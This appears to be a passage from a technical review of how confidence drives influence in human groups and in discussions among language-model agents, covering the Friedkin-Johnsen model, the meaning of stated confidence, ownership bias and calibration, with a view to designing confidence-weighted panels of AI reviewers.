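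Across all five questions, students who said at the start that they were unsure learned the most. About half of them were right by the last round, compared with a quarter of those who had started with a wrong answer. Different students went wrong on different questions, and those who had missed both logic puzzles did no worse overall than those who had missed neither. A record of who is usually right would therefore have been little help in spotting who was wrong on a particular question. Five questions are too few to show how common this pattern is.

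### What the gains depended on

Confidence helped when the group members had similar ability and the question didn't mislead most of them. Koriat's method also relied on two other conditions.

People had to mean roughly the same thing by their confidence ratings. Some people are usually more confident than others, and following the higher rating would favour them regardless of the question. Koriat therefore adjusted the ratings so that everyone had the same average and spread. This requires a series of ratings from each person, but it doesn't require knowing the correct answers. In his first study, the unadjusted ratings gave the same pattern, so the adjustment may not always be necessary.

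The other condition was that people made different mistakes. Koriat had some participants answer the same questions twice, a week apart, and took the answer each person was more confident in. On the items that most people got right, the more confident answers were 2.7 percentage points more accurate than the less confident ones. The gap had been 6.6 points when the answers came from two different people. Koriat attributes the smaller gap to a lack of independence, since one person's two sets of answers correlated at 0.63, while two people's answers correlated at 0.02.

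How often the rule helps depends on the mix of questions. In Koriat's line and shape tasks, following the more confident person gained 3.4 points over the better member on ordinary items and lost 6.7 points on misleading ones. At those rates, the rule improves the overall score as long as fewer than about a third of the items are misleading. Koriat therefore thinks that someone who can't tell the two kinds apart will generally do well to follow the more confident person.

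That advice depends on knowing roughly how common misleading questions are, which people may not know for a new kind of problem. The psychologist Ralph Hertwig, commenting on Koriat's results in The Psychologist, asked whether any cues could identify such questions in advance. The majority's answer can't, because the majority is confident on both misleading questions and others. Litvinova, Herzog and Hertwig (2016), in *Harnessing the wisdom*, recommend that people who are unsure which kind of problem they face ignore differences in confidence and average the judgments. Their evidence comes from repeated judgments by the same person, where the gains from following confidence are smaller.

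## What gives a language-model agent influence over others

Researchers can ask people in a group whose views swayed them, but they usually infer influence among language-model agents (instances of a language model in a discussion) by fitting the Friedkin-Johnsen model to each agent's beliefs. Bause and colleagues did this to study which agents become influential, and their results are the main support for the idea that discussion favours confident members.

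### Five agents, one language model

In each discussion, five agents first answered a multiple-choice question independently. Over five rounds, they then read one another's answers and reasoning and revised their own. All five ran on the same language model, either GPT-5.4 Mini, Qwen2.5-14B or Qwen2.5-72B. The researchers used 300 questions from MMLU-Pro (difficult exam questions in many subjects), 300 from BBQ (a test for social bias) and 100 from CommonsenseQA (CSQA). They ran everything three times with different random seeds.

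In the neutral condition, the agents had identical instructions and differed only through the randomness of text generation. In the other conditions, prompts gave them different roles, communication styles or areas of expertise, but Bause and colleagues still saw little difference in the agents' average performance. Their experiment can therefore show whether influence goes to the agent that happens to be right on a particular question. It provides much less evidence about whether a group of different models would identify its most reliable member, which is closer to the problem a panel's designer faces.

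The task also differed from reviewing, because the agents chose from a short list of answers. A reviewer assesses a piece of work, may have to notice that something is missing, and often gives a graded score. Confident reviewers may well gain influence in the same way, but this experiment did not test that.

### Measures of confidence, competence and influence

In every round, each agent reported a probability for each possible answer. Bause and colleagues calculated its confidence from the initial probabilities s_j, using their entropy, which measures how spread out they are:

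C_j = 1 − H(s_j) / log d, where H(s_j) = −Σ_c s_jc log s_jc.

Here d is the number of possible answers and c runs over them. Confidence is 0 if the agent spreads its probability evenly and 1 if it puts everything on one answer. With five options, an agent that puts 80% on one answer and 5% on each of the others has a confidence of 0.52. This is surprisingly lower than the 0.57 for an agent that splits its probability evenly between two answers and rules out the other three.

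Relative confidence is an agent's confidence divided by the second-highest confidence in the group. If three agents have confidences of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4, their relative confidences are 1.2, 1 and 0.8. Only the most confident agent can score above 1, and its score shows how far ahead of the runner-up it is.

Alignment is the similarity between an agent's initial belief and the group's average belief. The researchers also recorded whether an agent's favourite answer matched the group's, and how many other agents shared it.

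Competence here is the probability the agent initially assigned to the correct answer. This is narrower than a reviewer's overall chance of being right, because it describes one answer on one occasion.

They measured each agent's influence as its π from the fitted Friedkin-Johnsen model, divided by the highest π in the group. They also calculated each agent's "peer influence", which is the sum of the weights the other agents give it and leaves out stubbornness.

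### Which agents became influential

Bause and colleagues trained random forests, which combine the predictions of many decision trees, to predict influence from these measures. On data held back from training, one forest explained about 70% of the variation in influence (R² = 0.7). Another predicted whether an agent would be the most influential in its group and was right about 90% of the time, but always answering "no" would be right 80% of the time because only one agent in five is the most influential.

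In a simpler model, logistic regression, confidence and competence were the strongest positive predictors. Relative confidence predicted influence better than absolute confidence. Prompted roles and styles also mattered, as did alignment with the group. Confident agents had more peer influence, so the others appear to have given them more weight. According to Bause and colleagues, the agents did not explicitly share their probabilities with one another, so any effect of confidence on the others must have come through the answers and arguments.

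One or a few agents usually had most of the influence, and the groups nearly always ended in agreement. In one example, most agents began with a wrong answer and the most confident agent persuaded them to change it.

More competent agents also tended to be more influential, but influence was more strongly related to stubbornness than to competence. A designer would want the stronger relationship to be with competence.

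### Links that the method helps create

The strong relationship between stubbornness and influence follows largely from the definition of influence. In the formula V = (I − AW)⁻¹(I − A), the last factor, I − A, contains the agents' stubbornness values, γ, so an agent's influence is its own γ multiplied by a number that depends on the whole group. If an agent's γ is zero and another agent's isn't, its influence is zero, however much the others listen to it.

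Bause and colleagues have evidence that confident agents are more stubborn, and it doesn't depend on the Friedkin-Johnsen model. They counted how often agents switched to the majority's answer, and confident agents did so less often. But every agent's instructions included the sentence "If you believe your original answer is correct, keep it unchanged." An agent that follows this instruction will be more stubborn when it is more confident. The link might be weaker if agents were instructed to weigh all answers equally.

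The link also did not hold across language models. Agents running on Qwen2.5-14B were less confident than those on the other models, but also less likely to give in to a majority. In a panel that mixed these models, the less confident one might have more influence.

Confidence and competence are both calculated from an agent's initial probabilities, so they can rise together even if confidence carries no information about who is right. Suppose an agent's favourite answer on a ten-option question is correct 80% of the time, however sure the agent is. If it puts 90% on its favourite and splits the rest evenly, its competence, meaning the average probability it puts on the correct answer, is 0.72. If it puts only 50% on its favourite, its competence is 0.41. Confident agents would look more competent, although their answers were no more accurate.

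Comparing agents on the same question doesn't solve this. If all five favour the correct answer, the most confident one will nearly always be the most "competent" too. A better test would count how often the more confident agent is right when two agents give different answers.

### What five rounds of data can determine

The Friedkin-Johnsen model reproduced the agents' beliefs with a mean squared error of 0.002, or a typical error of about 0.045 in a probability. The mean squared error ranged from about 0.0003 for GPT-5.4 Mini on BBQ to about 0.006 for Qwen2.5-14B on CSQA.

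These errors are small, but the model had many free parameters. For each question, Bause and colleagues fitted 25 numbers: five values of stubbornness, five of retention and fifteen independent peer weights. A CSQA discussion provides 100 numbers to fit them to (five agents, five updates and four independent probabilities). A BBQ question has three options, so it provides only 50. Much of this data carries little information, since the probabilities of some answers stay close to zero throughout and beliefs barely move once the agents agree. They also fitted the model to complete discussions and did not test it on held-out rounds.

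Stubbornness is especially hard to estimate. At the first update, an agent's current belief is still its initial belief, so nobody can tell retention from stubbornness. Only later rounds can distinguish the two, and they provide little evidence if the agents mostly agree after one or two exchanges.

Small errors in stubbornness can then become large errors in influence. Suppose five agents give each other equal weight, have no retention, and each have a stubbornness of 0.01. Each agent's influence is then 0.20. Raising the first agent's stubbornness to 0.03 would raise its influence to 0.43. Yet over five rounds, no agent's belief would differ by more than 0.03 between the two cases, even if the first agent started at 1 and the others at 0, and that difference is smaller than the typical fitting error.

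Groups that reach agreement are likely to have low fitted stubbornness, so this situation should be common in the data. The fitting procedure failed in under 1% of cases. Bause and colleagues also removed the 4% of fits in which the calculation of π was numerically unstable, but the example above would easily pass that filter.

All this weakens their conclusion that discussion works like a "mixture of experts", a system that relies on different members for different questions. They infer this from how much the fitted values differed between questions. Some of that variation is probably noise, but it can't all be, because the forests predicted 70% of the variation in influence from the agents' initial beliefs.

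### Accuracy with and without discussion

Bause and colleagues compared the accuracy of the discussions with two ways of combining the agents' initial beliefs. One was a plain average. The other used a single set of Friedkin-Johnsen values for all questions, chosen to maximise performance, and so amounts to fixed weights. These are the percentages of correct answers, averaged over the three language models and four kinds of prompt:

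| | Plain average | Fixed weights | Discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 70.2 | 71.0 | 72.3 |
| BBQ | 88.2 | 89.0 | 89.0 |
| CSQA | 77.0 | 77.6 | 77.1 |

On MMLU-Pro, discussion beat the plain average in all twelve combinations of model and prompt. Qwen2.5-14B with role prompts gained the most, rising from 55.7% to 59.6%. On CSQA, discussion beat the plain average in only five of the twelve and fixed weights in only one. Discussion lowered Qwen2.5-14B's score there with style prompts from 77.7% to 76.3%, while fixed weights raised it to 78.7%. On BBQ, GPT-5.4 Mini with neutral prompts got 91.6% under all three methods.

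The neutral condition gives an idea of how much these figures can vary by chance. Its agents are identical, so fixed weights should have no real advantage over a plain average. But for GPT-5.4 Mini on MMLU-Pro, they raised accuracy from 80.4% to 82.0%, which must be due to chance or to fitting the weights to the test questions. Discussion reached 82.6%, only slightly more. The consistent gains on MMLU-Pro still suggest a real benefit there, although the twelve results are not independent because they all use the same questions.

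Discussion also gives agents more time to think, which could help even if they learned nothing from each other. Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) separated these two effects in *Who Convinced Whom?*. They had three agents debate questions and compared the results with those of agents that reconsidered their answers the same number of times without seeing anyone else's. They used three small open models and 2,400 questions, some of which had no correct answer.

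Where accuracy could be scored, debate was about one percentage point more accurate than a majority vote over the initial answers for two of the models. The gain for the third was smaller and statistically inconclusive. But the agents were unanimously wrong 3.1 to 7.4 percentage points more often after debate than after reconsidering alone, so unanimity after debate was a weaker sign that the answer was right.

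Batra and colleagues also found that agents often changed their minds before working through the arguments. They interrupted agents that had read the others' messages but had not yet written any reasoning, and made them answer at once. Among Qwen3.5-9B agents that would go on to change their answer, 65% already gave the new one, compared with 22% when agents reconsidered alone. A stated track record swayed agents more than professional status did, which suggests that agents respond to signs of reliability other than confidence when such signs are available.

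### High and low scores for the same model

Abedini, Mavali and colleagues (2026), who had earlier applied the Friedkin-Johnsen model to security, reported a very good fit in *Don't Trust Stubborn Neighbors*. They asked agents to give a probability for each answer over ten rounds of discussion. Across six language models and two sets of questions, the fitted model explained between 85% and 98% of the variation in these probabilities. When they fitted it only through round seven and used it to predict the last three rounds, it explained between 77% and 97%. They also found that a single stubborn agent can dominate a group.

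Predicting the later rounds is a better test than fitting a complete discussion, but it may be an easy one. Abedini and colleagues note that discussions usually settle in fewer than ten rounds. After that, predicting that each belief will stay the same would probably score well too.

Pokharel and Dantu used a harder test, measuring how well the Friedkin-Johnsen model predicted changes in belief from one round to the next in a new discussion of the same problem. Three agents diagnosed diseases from lists of symptoms, and each saw only one other agent's answer. The Friedkin-Johnsen model explained 4% of the variation in changes for Llama-3.1-70B, 10% for Qwen3-32B and 12% for gpt-oss-20b. Even on the discussions used for fitting, it explained only 30% to 37%. The tasks and language models differ from those of Abedini and colleagues, so the scores aren't directly comparable. Clearly, though,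 a model can describe what agents believe much better than how their beliefs change, and an estimate of influence depends on those changes.

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, asked agents what kind of person Noah is, a topic with no facts to recall. Five agents started with stances from strongly positive to strongly negative and discussed him for 20 rounds. A separate program scored the sentiment of each message. When all five agents ran on the same language model, the quality of the fit depended heavily on the model, with a total error about 14 times as large for Mistral Large as for DeepSeek V3. Average stubbornness was low for every model, between 0.02 and 0.18.

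He and colleagues also ran a discussion among five different language models, which is closer to a mixed panel of reviewers. Putting their fitted values into the formula for π gives Mistral Large more than 99% of the influence. Its fitted stubbornness was only 0.14, but the others had 0.001 or exactly zero. In a parallel discussion, whose prompts did not keep reminding the agents of their initial opinions, the weights fitted with DeGroot's rule give Mistral Large 36% of the influence. He and colleagues warn that a different assignment of starting stances could change who influences whom, so neither number is a reliable measure of how persuasive Mistral Large is in general.

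Researchers can also make agents follow the Friedkin-Johnsen model. Akbar, Platnick and colleagues (2026), in *Bayesian Belief Layer for Controllable Opinion Dynamics in LLM Agents*, kept each agent's belief outside the language model and updated it with a formula. The language model only turned beliefs into messages and messages back into numbers. Final beliefs matched the theory closely, with an R² between 0.93 and 0.99, as expected because the researchers had built the rule in.

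The language still introduced errors. In groups of very open agents, theory predicted agreement near the initial average of 0.50. Agents using GPT-5.4 settled there, but those using Llama 4 Scout settled at 0.01, because small misreadings in one direction accumulated.

### Opinions that leave the range

Pokharel and Dantu also measured how often opinions move outside the range of the initial ones, which cannot happen in the Friedkin-Johnsen model. The probability of the correct diagnosis rose more than 0.10 above every agent's initial value in 77% of discussions with Llama-3.1-70B, compared with 23% for Qwen3-32B and 27% for gpt-oss-20b. In one case, the probability of COVID rose from 0.60 to 0.93. Despite these increases, Llama's groups reached the correct diagnosis least often, in 43% of discussions compared with 57% for the other two models.

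Pokharel and Dantu propose that each agent is drawn toward its own hidden belief, which may differ from its first answer. Adding this belief to their model raised the share of changes it could predict from 4% to 44% for Llama, but didn't help on average for Qwen3 and made predictions much worse for gpt-oss. They also found that five updates per discussion were too few to estimate these hidden pulls reliably for individual agents, even though they fitted fewer peer-influence values than Bause and colleagues.

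Studies of larger networks found a similar pull on all the agents. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, found that agents usually came to agree, but not on the opinion DeGroot's rule predicted. The opinion they reached depended strongly on the topic and the language model's leanings, and hardly at all on their starting opinions.

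Probine, Bayiz and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs*, measured the size of this pull. They simulated networks of 30 agents discussing climate change, vaccines or gun control, and added a term to the Friedkin-Johnsen model:

x(k+1) = λ_avg W x(k) + λ_0 x(0) + λ_b b.

Here b is a single opinion that attracts every agent, and the three λ weights add up to 1. Adding b reduced the error in the predicted average opinion by up to 88%. Adding stubbornness barely improved on DeGroot's rule, and the fitted λ_0 was never above 0.04.

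The initial opinions contribute a share of λ_0/(λ_0 + λ_b) to the settled opinion, and b contributes the rest. With the fitted values, this share is at most 12% for any combination of model and topic. The influences of all 30 agents would then add up to 0.12 or less, whereas the original model requires them to add up to 1.

Probine and colleagues' results may differ from Bause and colleagues' good fits partly because the agents started from different positions. Probine and colleagues told agents which stance to take, so an agent could start far from the language model's default view and drift back toward it. When agents choose their own first answers, as they did in the question-answering experiments, their initial beliefs already include that view. Reviewers judging a piece of work would normally choose their own first verdicts too.

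Probine and colleagues also tested estimating a separate weight for every pair of agents. These weights fitted the training data slightly better but made little difference on new discussions. For Llama 3.1 on climate change, they raised the error in predicting the average opinion from 0.25 to 0.31. Bause and colleagues also used a separate peer weight for each pair, and they estimated each weight from a single discussion.

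Some language models move away from the opinion they have just heard. *Network Topology Does Not Matter* (Dhayalkar, 2026) measured this in 73,080 short exchanges with eight small models of 0.5 to 9 billion parameters. It calculated the weight an agent gives a peer by dividing the change in the agent's belief by the peer's belief minus the agent's original belief. If an agent at 0.6 hears from a peer at 0.4 and moves to 0.65, the weight is −0.25. Averaging with positive weights can't produce such a move. The weights also changed with the wording of the message, so an agent's influence doesn't depend only on who is talking to whom. In simulations based on these measurements, large groups running on four of the eight models became confident in false claims.

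These departures from the averaging rule can make confident agents look more influential than they are. Suppose five agents favour the same answer, one with a probability of 0.9 and the others with 0.7. The other four grow surer because all five agree, and everyone ends at 0.9. The Friedkin-Johnsen model can match this outcome only by giving the first agent all the influence, because any other weighted average of the initial beliefs is below 0.9. A researcher using the model would wrongly conclude that the most confident agent had persuaded the rest.

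This error is less likely when agents start with different answers, because a researcher can see which answer the agents end up choosing. Bause and colleagues counted how often agents switched to the majority in discussions like these. Their counts support the claim that confident agents hold out longer, but counting how often confident agents bring others over to their own answer would test influence more directly.

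## What a model's stated confidence measures

Bause and colleagues calculated confidence from probabilities the agents wrote. Other researchers use the word for quantities they obtain quite differently. Designers who choose different measures may end up with very different weights.

### Four signals

The easiest way to get a confidence signal is to ask the reviewer how sure it is, as a percentage or in words such as "highly likely". Tao, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Uncertainty Estimation and Calibration of Large Language Models*, also had a second language model infer confidence from hedging words in the answer, such as "probably". The second model tended to score small models' answers as uncertain when those models ignored the instructions, so the scores partly measured failure to follow instructions. A stated number can also mostly reflect a model's habit of giving certain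 numbers. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026), a test of six frontier models, the stated number was a far better guide to which model had answered than to whether the answer was right.

A stated spread gives a probability for every option, including those the reviewer didn't choose. Users can see it just as they can see a single stated confidence, but the two may not match. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) asked models about each of four options separately. Only one option could be right, but the confidences added up to well over 100% on average, and to about 315% in the most extreme case. A model that gives its chosen answer 90% may therefore give another option 60% if asked about that option.

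The third signal is the probability of the answer's tokens, the words or parts of words that a language model generates one at a time. At each step the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. If the answer has n tokens with probabilities p₁ to pₙ, researchers often take their geometric mean:

c = (p₁ · p₂ · … · pₙ)^(1/n).

An answer whose three tokens have probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.5 scores 0.71, their geometric mean. Calculating the score requires access to the token probabilities, which many providers don't offer. Other reviewers see the score only if the designer passes it on. The score describes one wording, so it can be low for an answer that the model could have phrased in several ways. A variant called P(True) avoids this problem by showing the model its answer, asking whether the answer is true, and reading the probability of "true".

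The designer can measure agreement among repeated samples by asking the same question many times and counting how often the same answer comes back. This works with any model, but ten samples cost ten times as much as one, and only the designer sees the result. A model with a firm misconception will give the same wrong answer every time.

### One verdict, four values

Suppose a reviewer writes out its reasoning about a code patch and concludes "accept", although the patch has a bug. Two other reviewers say "reject", each with a confidence of 70%. Under the log-odds formula, their combined weight is 1.69. The first reviewer's weight depends on the signal:

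| Signal | Confidence in "accept" | Weight | Panel's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated number | 90% | 2.20 | Accept |
| Stated spread | 70% | 0.85 | Reject |
| Token probability | 99% | 4.60 | Accept |
| Agreement among ten samples | 60% | 0.41 | Reject |

All four measurements could be correct. The token probability is high because the reasoning has already settled what the next word will be. Each new sample starts the reasoning afresh, and four of the ten runs notice the bug. The stated number is a rating of the finished verdict, while the spread also requires a number for rejection. (Had all ten samples agreed, the formula would have given the reviewer infinite weight, so a designer who uses agreement needs to cap it.)

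Real signals also move apart. Tran (2026), in *Not One Belief*, asked the model Qwen2.5-7B 200 trivia questions, followed each answer with a further message, and recorded how several signals changed:

| Follow-up message | Accuracy | Stated number | Token probability | P(True) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asks for the answer again | −0.03 | −0.10 | +0.14 | +0.01 |
| Objects and gives a wrong answer | −0.15 | −0.17 | +0.02 | −0.26 |
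| Objects and gives the right answer | +0.25 | −0.15 | +0.09 | 0.00 |

When the message contained the right answer, accuracy rose from about 60% to 85%, but the model's stated confidence fell. Other models showed different patterns, but their signals also diverged.

### Confidence as readiness to commit

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, tested whether stated confidence is best understood as an estimate of being right. A model first answered a question and then, in a separate call, rated its confidence in that answer, either on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain" or as a number from 0 to 100. These prompts didn't mention a second stage. In that stage, the model saw the question and its answer again and chose either to commit to the answer, which would then go to a fictitious user, or to reply "I don't know".

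Kumaran could then compare how well the same rating predicted whether the answer was right and whether the model committed to it. The measure was AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. It can compare committed and withheld answers in the same way. A value of 0.5 means the ratings do no better than chance, and 1 means they separate the two groups perfectly.

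Gemma 3 27B, Gemma 4 31B, GPT-4o and Qwen3 235B each took two multiple-choice tests, answering without reasoning first. Their ten-step confidence ratings predicted correctness with an AUROC of only 0.53 to 0.65. The ratings predicted commitment better in all eight model-test combinations, by a median of 0.13. Token probability was better at predicting correctness, with an AUROC of 0.62 to 0.80, and predicted commitment about equally well, with a median difference of 0.02.

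Kumaran also ran four tests on four models that reason before answering: Gemini 3 Flash, Kimi K2, GPT-oss-120B and Qwen3 235B in its reasoning mode. Their stated confidence predicted commitment better than correctness in 15 of the 16 combinations of model and test, by a median of 0.16. But token probability lost its advantage over stated confidence, which predicted correctness better in four of the seven combinations where Kumaran could compare the two. Token probability was available for only two of the models, and Kumaran usually had to read it just before the reasoning ended, because after long reasoning the final answer's probability is often close to 1 whether or not the answer is right. It is therefore not an obvious replacement for stated confidence in a panel of reasoning models.

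Stated confidence could predict a model's decisions to commit better than it predicts correctness even if it contained only an estimate of correctness. For example, if a model commits whenever its estimate exceeds 70%, the estimate will predict its decisions perfectly but its accuracy imperfectly. For the models that didn't reason, Kumaran therefore removed the part of each confidence rating that token probability could predict. The remainder still predicted commitment (median AUROC 0.64), but it predicted correctness about as well as chance (median 0.49).

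This remainder might still be a mistaken estimate of correctness. If a model confuses two people with the same name, the confusion could raise its rating and later make it commit, without affecting the token probability. Kumaran's test can't distinguish such a lasting error from a separate readiness to commit. The distinction matters little to someone designing a panel, because neither helps to identify right answers.

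The evidence from inside the network comes mainly from Gemma 4. Kumaran recorded the model's activations just after it answered, before it saw the second-stage prompt, and trained simple classifiers on them. One predicted the later decision with an AUROC of 0.94, while the other predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUROC of only 0.66. At the end of the question, before Gemma 4 had an answer, the figures were 0.68 and 0.53, so most of the information about the decision appeared along with the answer. Gemma 3 showed a similar difference between the two predictions.

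Kumaran then changed the activations directly, along the difference between high and low stated confidence after removing the part shared with token probability. Pushing Gemma 4 toward low confidence made it withhold more answers. Pushing it toward high confidence had less effect, perhaps because it withheld only about 15% of its answers anyway. A corresponding change based on token probability also altered its decisions, so readiness to commit to an answer depends on both stated confidence and token probability.

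Other studies of language models' internals fit this account. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) finds that a model forms its stated confidence after answering, by judging how well the answer fits the question, and makes little use of the information that produced the answer. *Wired for Overconfidence* (2026) finds that the part of the network that inflates stated confidence responds to the answer the model has committed to, largely regardless of whether it is correct. The model may contain better information that goes unused, since *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) describes questions on which stated confidence was near chance while classifiers trained on the activations reached 0.6 to 0.8.

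### How the measurement changes the comparison

Any claim that token probability beats stated confidence depends on how the researcher measures token probability. In *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, Kim and Kang (2026) held fixed each answer, its stated confidence and whether it was marked right or wrong. They changed only the text before the answer when measuring its token probability. They tested five open models on four sets of questions, for a total of 20 settings.

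The same answers had an average token probability of 0.15 when they followed the bare question and "Answer:", and 0.73 when they followed the prompt that had originally produced them, which asked for a best guess and the probability that it was right. The ranking of the answers by token probability changed too. Token probability predicted correctness with an average AUROC of 0.57 after the bare question and 0.76 after the original prompt. Stated confidence scored 0.70 in both comparisons, so it looked better than token probability after the bare question and worse after the original prompt.

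The new text moved the difference between the two signals by 0.189 on average, while the difference after the bare question averaged 0.145 in size. Kim and Kang also used expected calibration error, which groups answers by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. By that measure, the text moved the difference by 0.287, compared with an initial 0.304. Under each measure, the text clearly changed which signal was better in eight of the 20 settings.

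Most of the shift came from the instruction. Asking for a short guess, without mentioning confidence, erased the average advantage of stated confidence in AUROC. This is probably because a model often answers a bare question with a full sentence, so a one-word answer to a bare question has a low probability even when the model would use that word later in its sentence.

When the models chose from lettered options, AUROC shifted by only 0.043 on average, and the shift never changed which signal was better. Kumaran's comparison of the two signals in models that didn't reason used numbered options and asked only for the number, so this problem probably affects it much less. An AI reviewer that picks a score from a fixed scale is similar to that setup. The risk is greater when the verdict is free text, or when the designer reads the probability under a different prompt from the one that produced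 the verdict.

Stated confidence also depended on wording. For these tests, Kim and Kang supplied the answer and let the model write only the probability. On trivia questions, the model gave a correct answer in its standard form a probability 11 percentage points higher than the same answer under another accepted name. Across all the questions, it rated a correct answer only 6 points higher than another model's plausible wrong answer.

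### A model's own answers

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found another influence on confidence, which they call ownership bias. They put the same answer in either the user's turn or the model's own turn of a chat, then asked the model how likely the answer was to be correct. They tested six open models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions.

The models were more confident in an answer when it appeared as their own. The paper's headline figure is an increase of "up to 26%". The average increase was 26.8 percentage points when models chose a phrase such as "very high", 18.1 when they gave a percentage and 15.8 with P(True). For GPT-5.2, the increases were 22.2, 11.2 and 7.6 points respectively.

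The models wouldn't necessarily have chosen these "own" answers, because the researchers placed each of the four options in the model's turn, one after another, and three were wrong. Labelling an answer as the model's own was enough to raise confidence, even without any reasoning in its favour. The prompts for percentages also differed slightly, using "your answer" in one case and "the answer" in the other. The effect also appeared in tests with open-ended questions, including grade-school mathematics.

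A designer can reduce the effect by presenting a reviewer's verdict as the user's before asking for a confidence rating, which made the ratings more accurate in these tests. This matters more in a panel of different models, because the size of the effect varies between them. With phrases, it was 46 points for the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 but under 3 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. If each model rated its own verdicts, Qwen3 would have an advantage over Llama unrelated to the work under review.

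### Commitment and persistence in a panel

If stated confidence partly reflects readiness to commit, it may predict which reviewers will keep their answers in a discussion better than it predicts which are right. This is an inference, because Kumaran's models decided alone, with nobody arguing against them. The inference would explain how confident members could gain influence without being more accurate, since a member that keeps its answer has high stubbornness in the Friedkin-Johnsen model. It also fits Bause and colleagues' finding that confident agents switched to the majority's answer less often.

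An experiment with groups of agents gives the inference little support. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studied five GPT-4o agents on questions where their first answers differed. Confidence in the first answer differed only modestly between agents that kept their answers and agents that changed them. How many others shared an agent's answer and how many backed the most popular wrong one were better predictors than confidence of whether the agent would abandon a correct answer for a wrong one. However, Hao and colleagues derived confidence from token probabilities, which may behave differently from a stated number. Many changes also had nothing to do with the other agents, since 37% of answers changed when agents were asked to reconsider without seeing anyone else's.

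Persistence also depends heavily on what the prompt shows. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, gave Gemma 3 12B advice that supposedly came from another model. Gemma changed its answer 13.1% of the time when it could see its original answer and 32.5% when it couldn't. In *Silent Dissent* (2026), Qwen3.5-4B switched to the majority's answer on 8% of questions when it could see its earlier answer and on 89% when it couldn't. A designer could therefore make a reviewer much more persistent by showing it its earlier answer, without changing its competence.

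The main objection to the inference is that one signal can carry information about both commitment and correctness. Kumaran's models withheld wrong answers more often than right ones in every combination of model and test, so readiness to commit was a sign of being right. If a reviewer is right 60% of the time, and withholds 20% of its right verdicts and 35% of its wrong ones, then 65% of the verdicts it commits to would be right, compared with 46% of those it withholds. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) reports an earlier experiment in which stated confidence and token probability each helped to predict whether a model would answer, even after accounting for the other.

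The reply gives a designer some reason to use stated confidence, but the weight should reflect only the part that tracks correctness. In the example, a committed verdict should get a log-odds weight of about 0.61, even if the reviewer states 90% confidence, for which the formula would give 2.20. Discussion can make this overweighting worse. If persistent reviewers have already drawn the others toward their verdicts, weighting the final verdicts by initial stated confidence would double-count the persistent reviewers' readiness to commit.

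## How closely stated confidence follows accuracy

The log-odds formula assigns a weight of 2.20 to a verdict given with 90% confidence, on the assumption that such verdicts are right nine times in ten. A designer can check this only by comparing stated confidence with how often the answers are correct. Researchers have done so for many language models, including AI reviewers.

### Calibration, discrimination and comparability

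A reviewer is calibrated if, among the verdicts it gives with confidence q, a share q are right:

P(right | c = q) = q for every q.

The usual measure of how far a model falls short of this is expected calibration error (ECE):

ECE = Σ_m (n_m / n) · |acc_m − conf_m|,

where n_m of the n answers fall in confidence bin m, with accuracy acc_m and mean confidence conf_m. An ECE of 0.10 means that confidence misses accuracy by 10 percentage points on average. ECE doesn't give the direction of the miss, so many studies also report overconfidence, which is mean confidence minus accuracy.

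A calibrated reviewer's confidence may still not help identify which of its verdicts are right. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the example of a model that always states 70% confidence and is right 70% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. AUROC measures this ability, called discrimination. The model's AUROC is 0.5, because a tie in confidence between a right answer and a wrong one counts as half.

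The following three imaginary reviewers each get 70 out of 100 items right:

| Stated confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| 70% on every item | 0 | 0.50 |
| 99% on the right verdicts, 95% on the wrong ones | 0.28 | 1.00 |
| 90% on 50 items (45 right), 50% on the other 50 (25 right) | 0 | 0.74 |

Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* that AUROC stays the same under any rescaling that preserves the order of the confidences. If the second reviewer stated 60% and 40% instead of 99% and 95%, its AUROC would still be 1, but its weight in a panel would change greatly.

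Comparability means that the same stated confidence implies the same chance of being right for every reviewer. A confidence-weighted panel needs this because it compares confidence across reviewers to weight their votes. Suppose reviewer A always says 95% and is right 70% of the time, while reviewer B always says 70% and is right 80% of the time. The formula gives A a weight of 2.94 and B a weight of 0.85, although their accuracy would justify 0.85 and 1.39. A wins every disagreement, so the pair is right 70% of the time, less often than B alone. Even with two more reviewers like B, A would still decide every case, because the three would have a combined weight of only 2.54. If those three erred independently, a majority vote among them would be right about 90% of the time.

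If every reviewer were perfectly calibrated on the work at hand, their confidence numbers would be comparable, but the numbers can be comparable without calibration. If a stated 90% meant a 75% chance of being right for every reviewer, the panel would overstate its certainty but could still tell which of two verdicts was more likely to be right.

### Hard and easy questions

In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models on six sets of questions. On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their answers and were right 79% of the time.

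The average obscures a pattern psychologists call the hard-easy effect. The models were overconfident on logic problems from a law school entrance exam, where they averaged 58.6% correct. On easy science questions and reading comprehension, all but the smallest model, Llama 3.1 8B, were underconfident. One would expect this if confidence follows difficulty only loosely, because accuracy then falls more than confidence on hard questions and rises more on easy ones.

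Question sets differ in more than difficulty, so Michael and colleagues built a test called LifeEval in which they could vary difficulty alone. Each question gives a person's sex and an age the person has already reached. The model predicts the age at which the person will die and states the probability that its prediction is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. US life tables give the actual probability. The models' average stated probability was 34.2% for predictions within one year, compared with an actual 9.6%, and 80.5% for predictions within 20 years, compared with an actual 92.0%.

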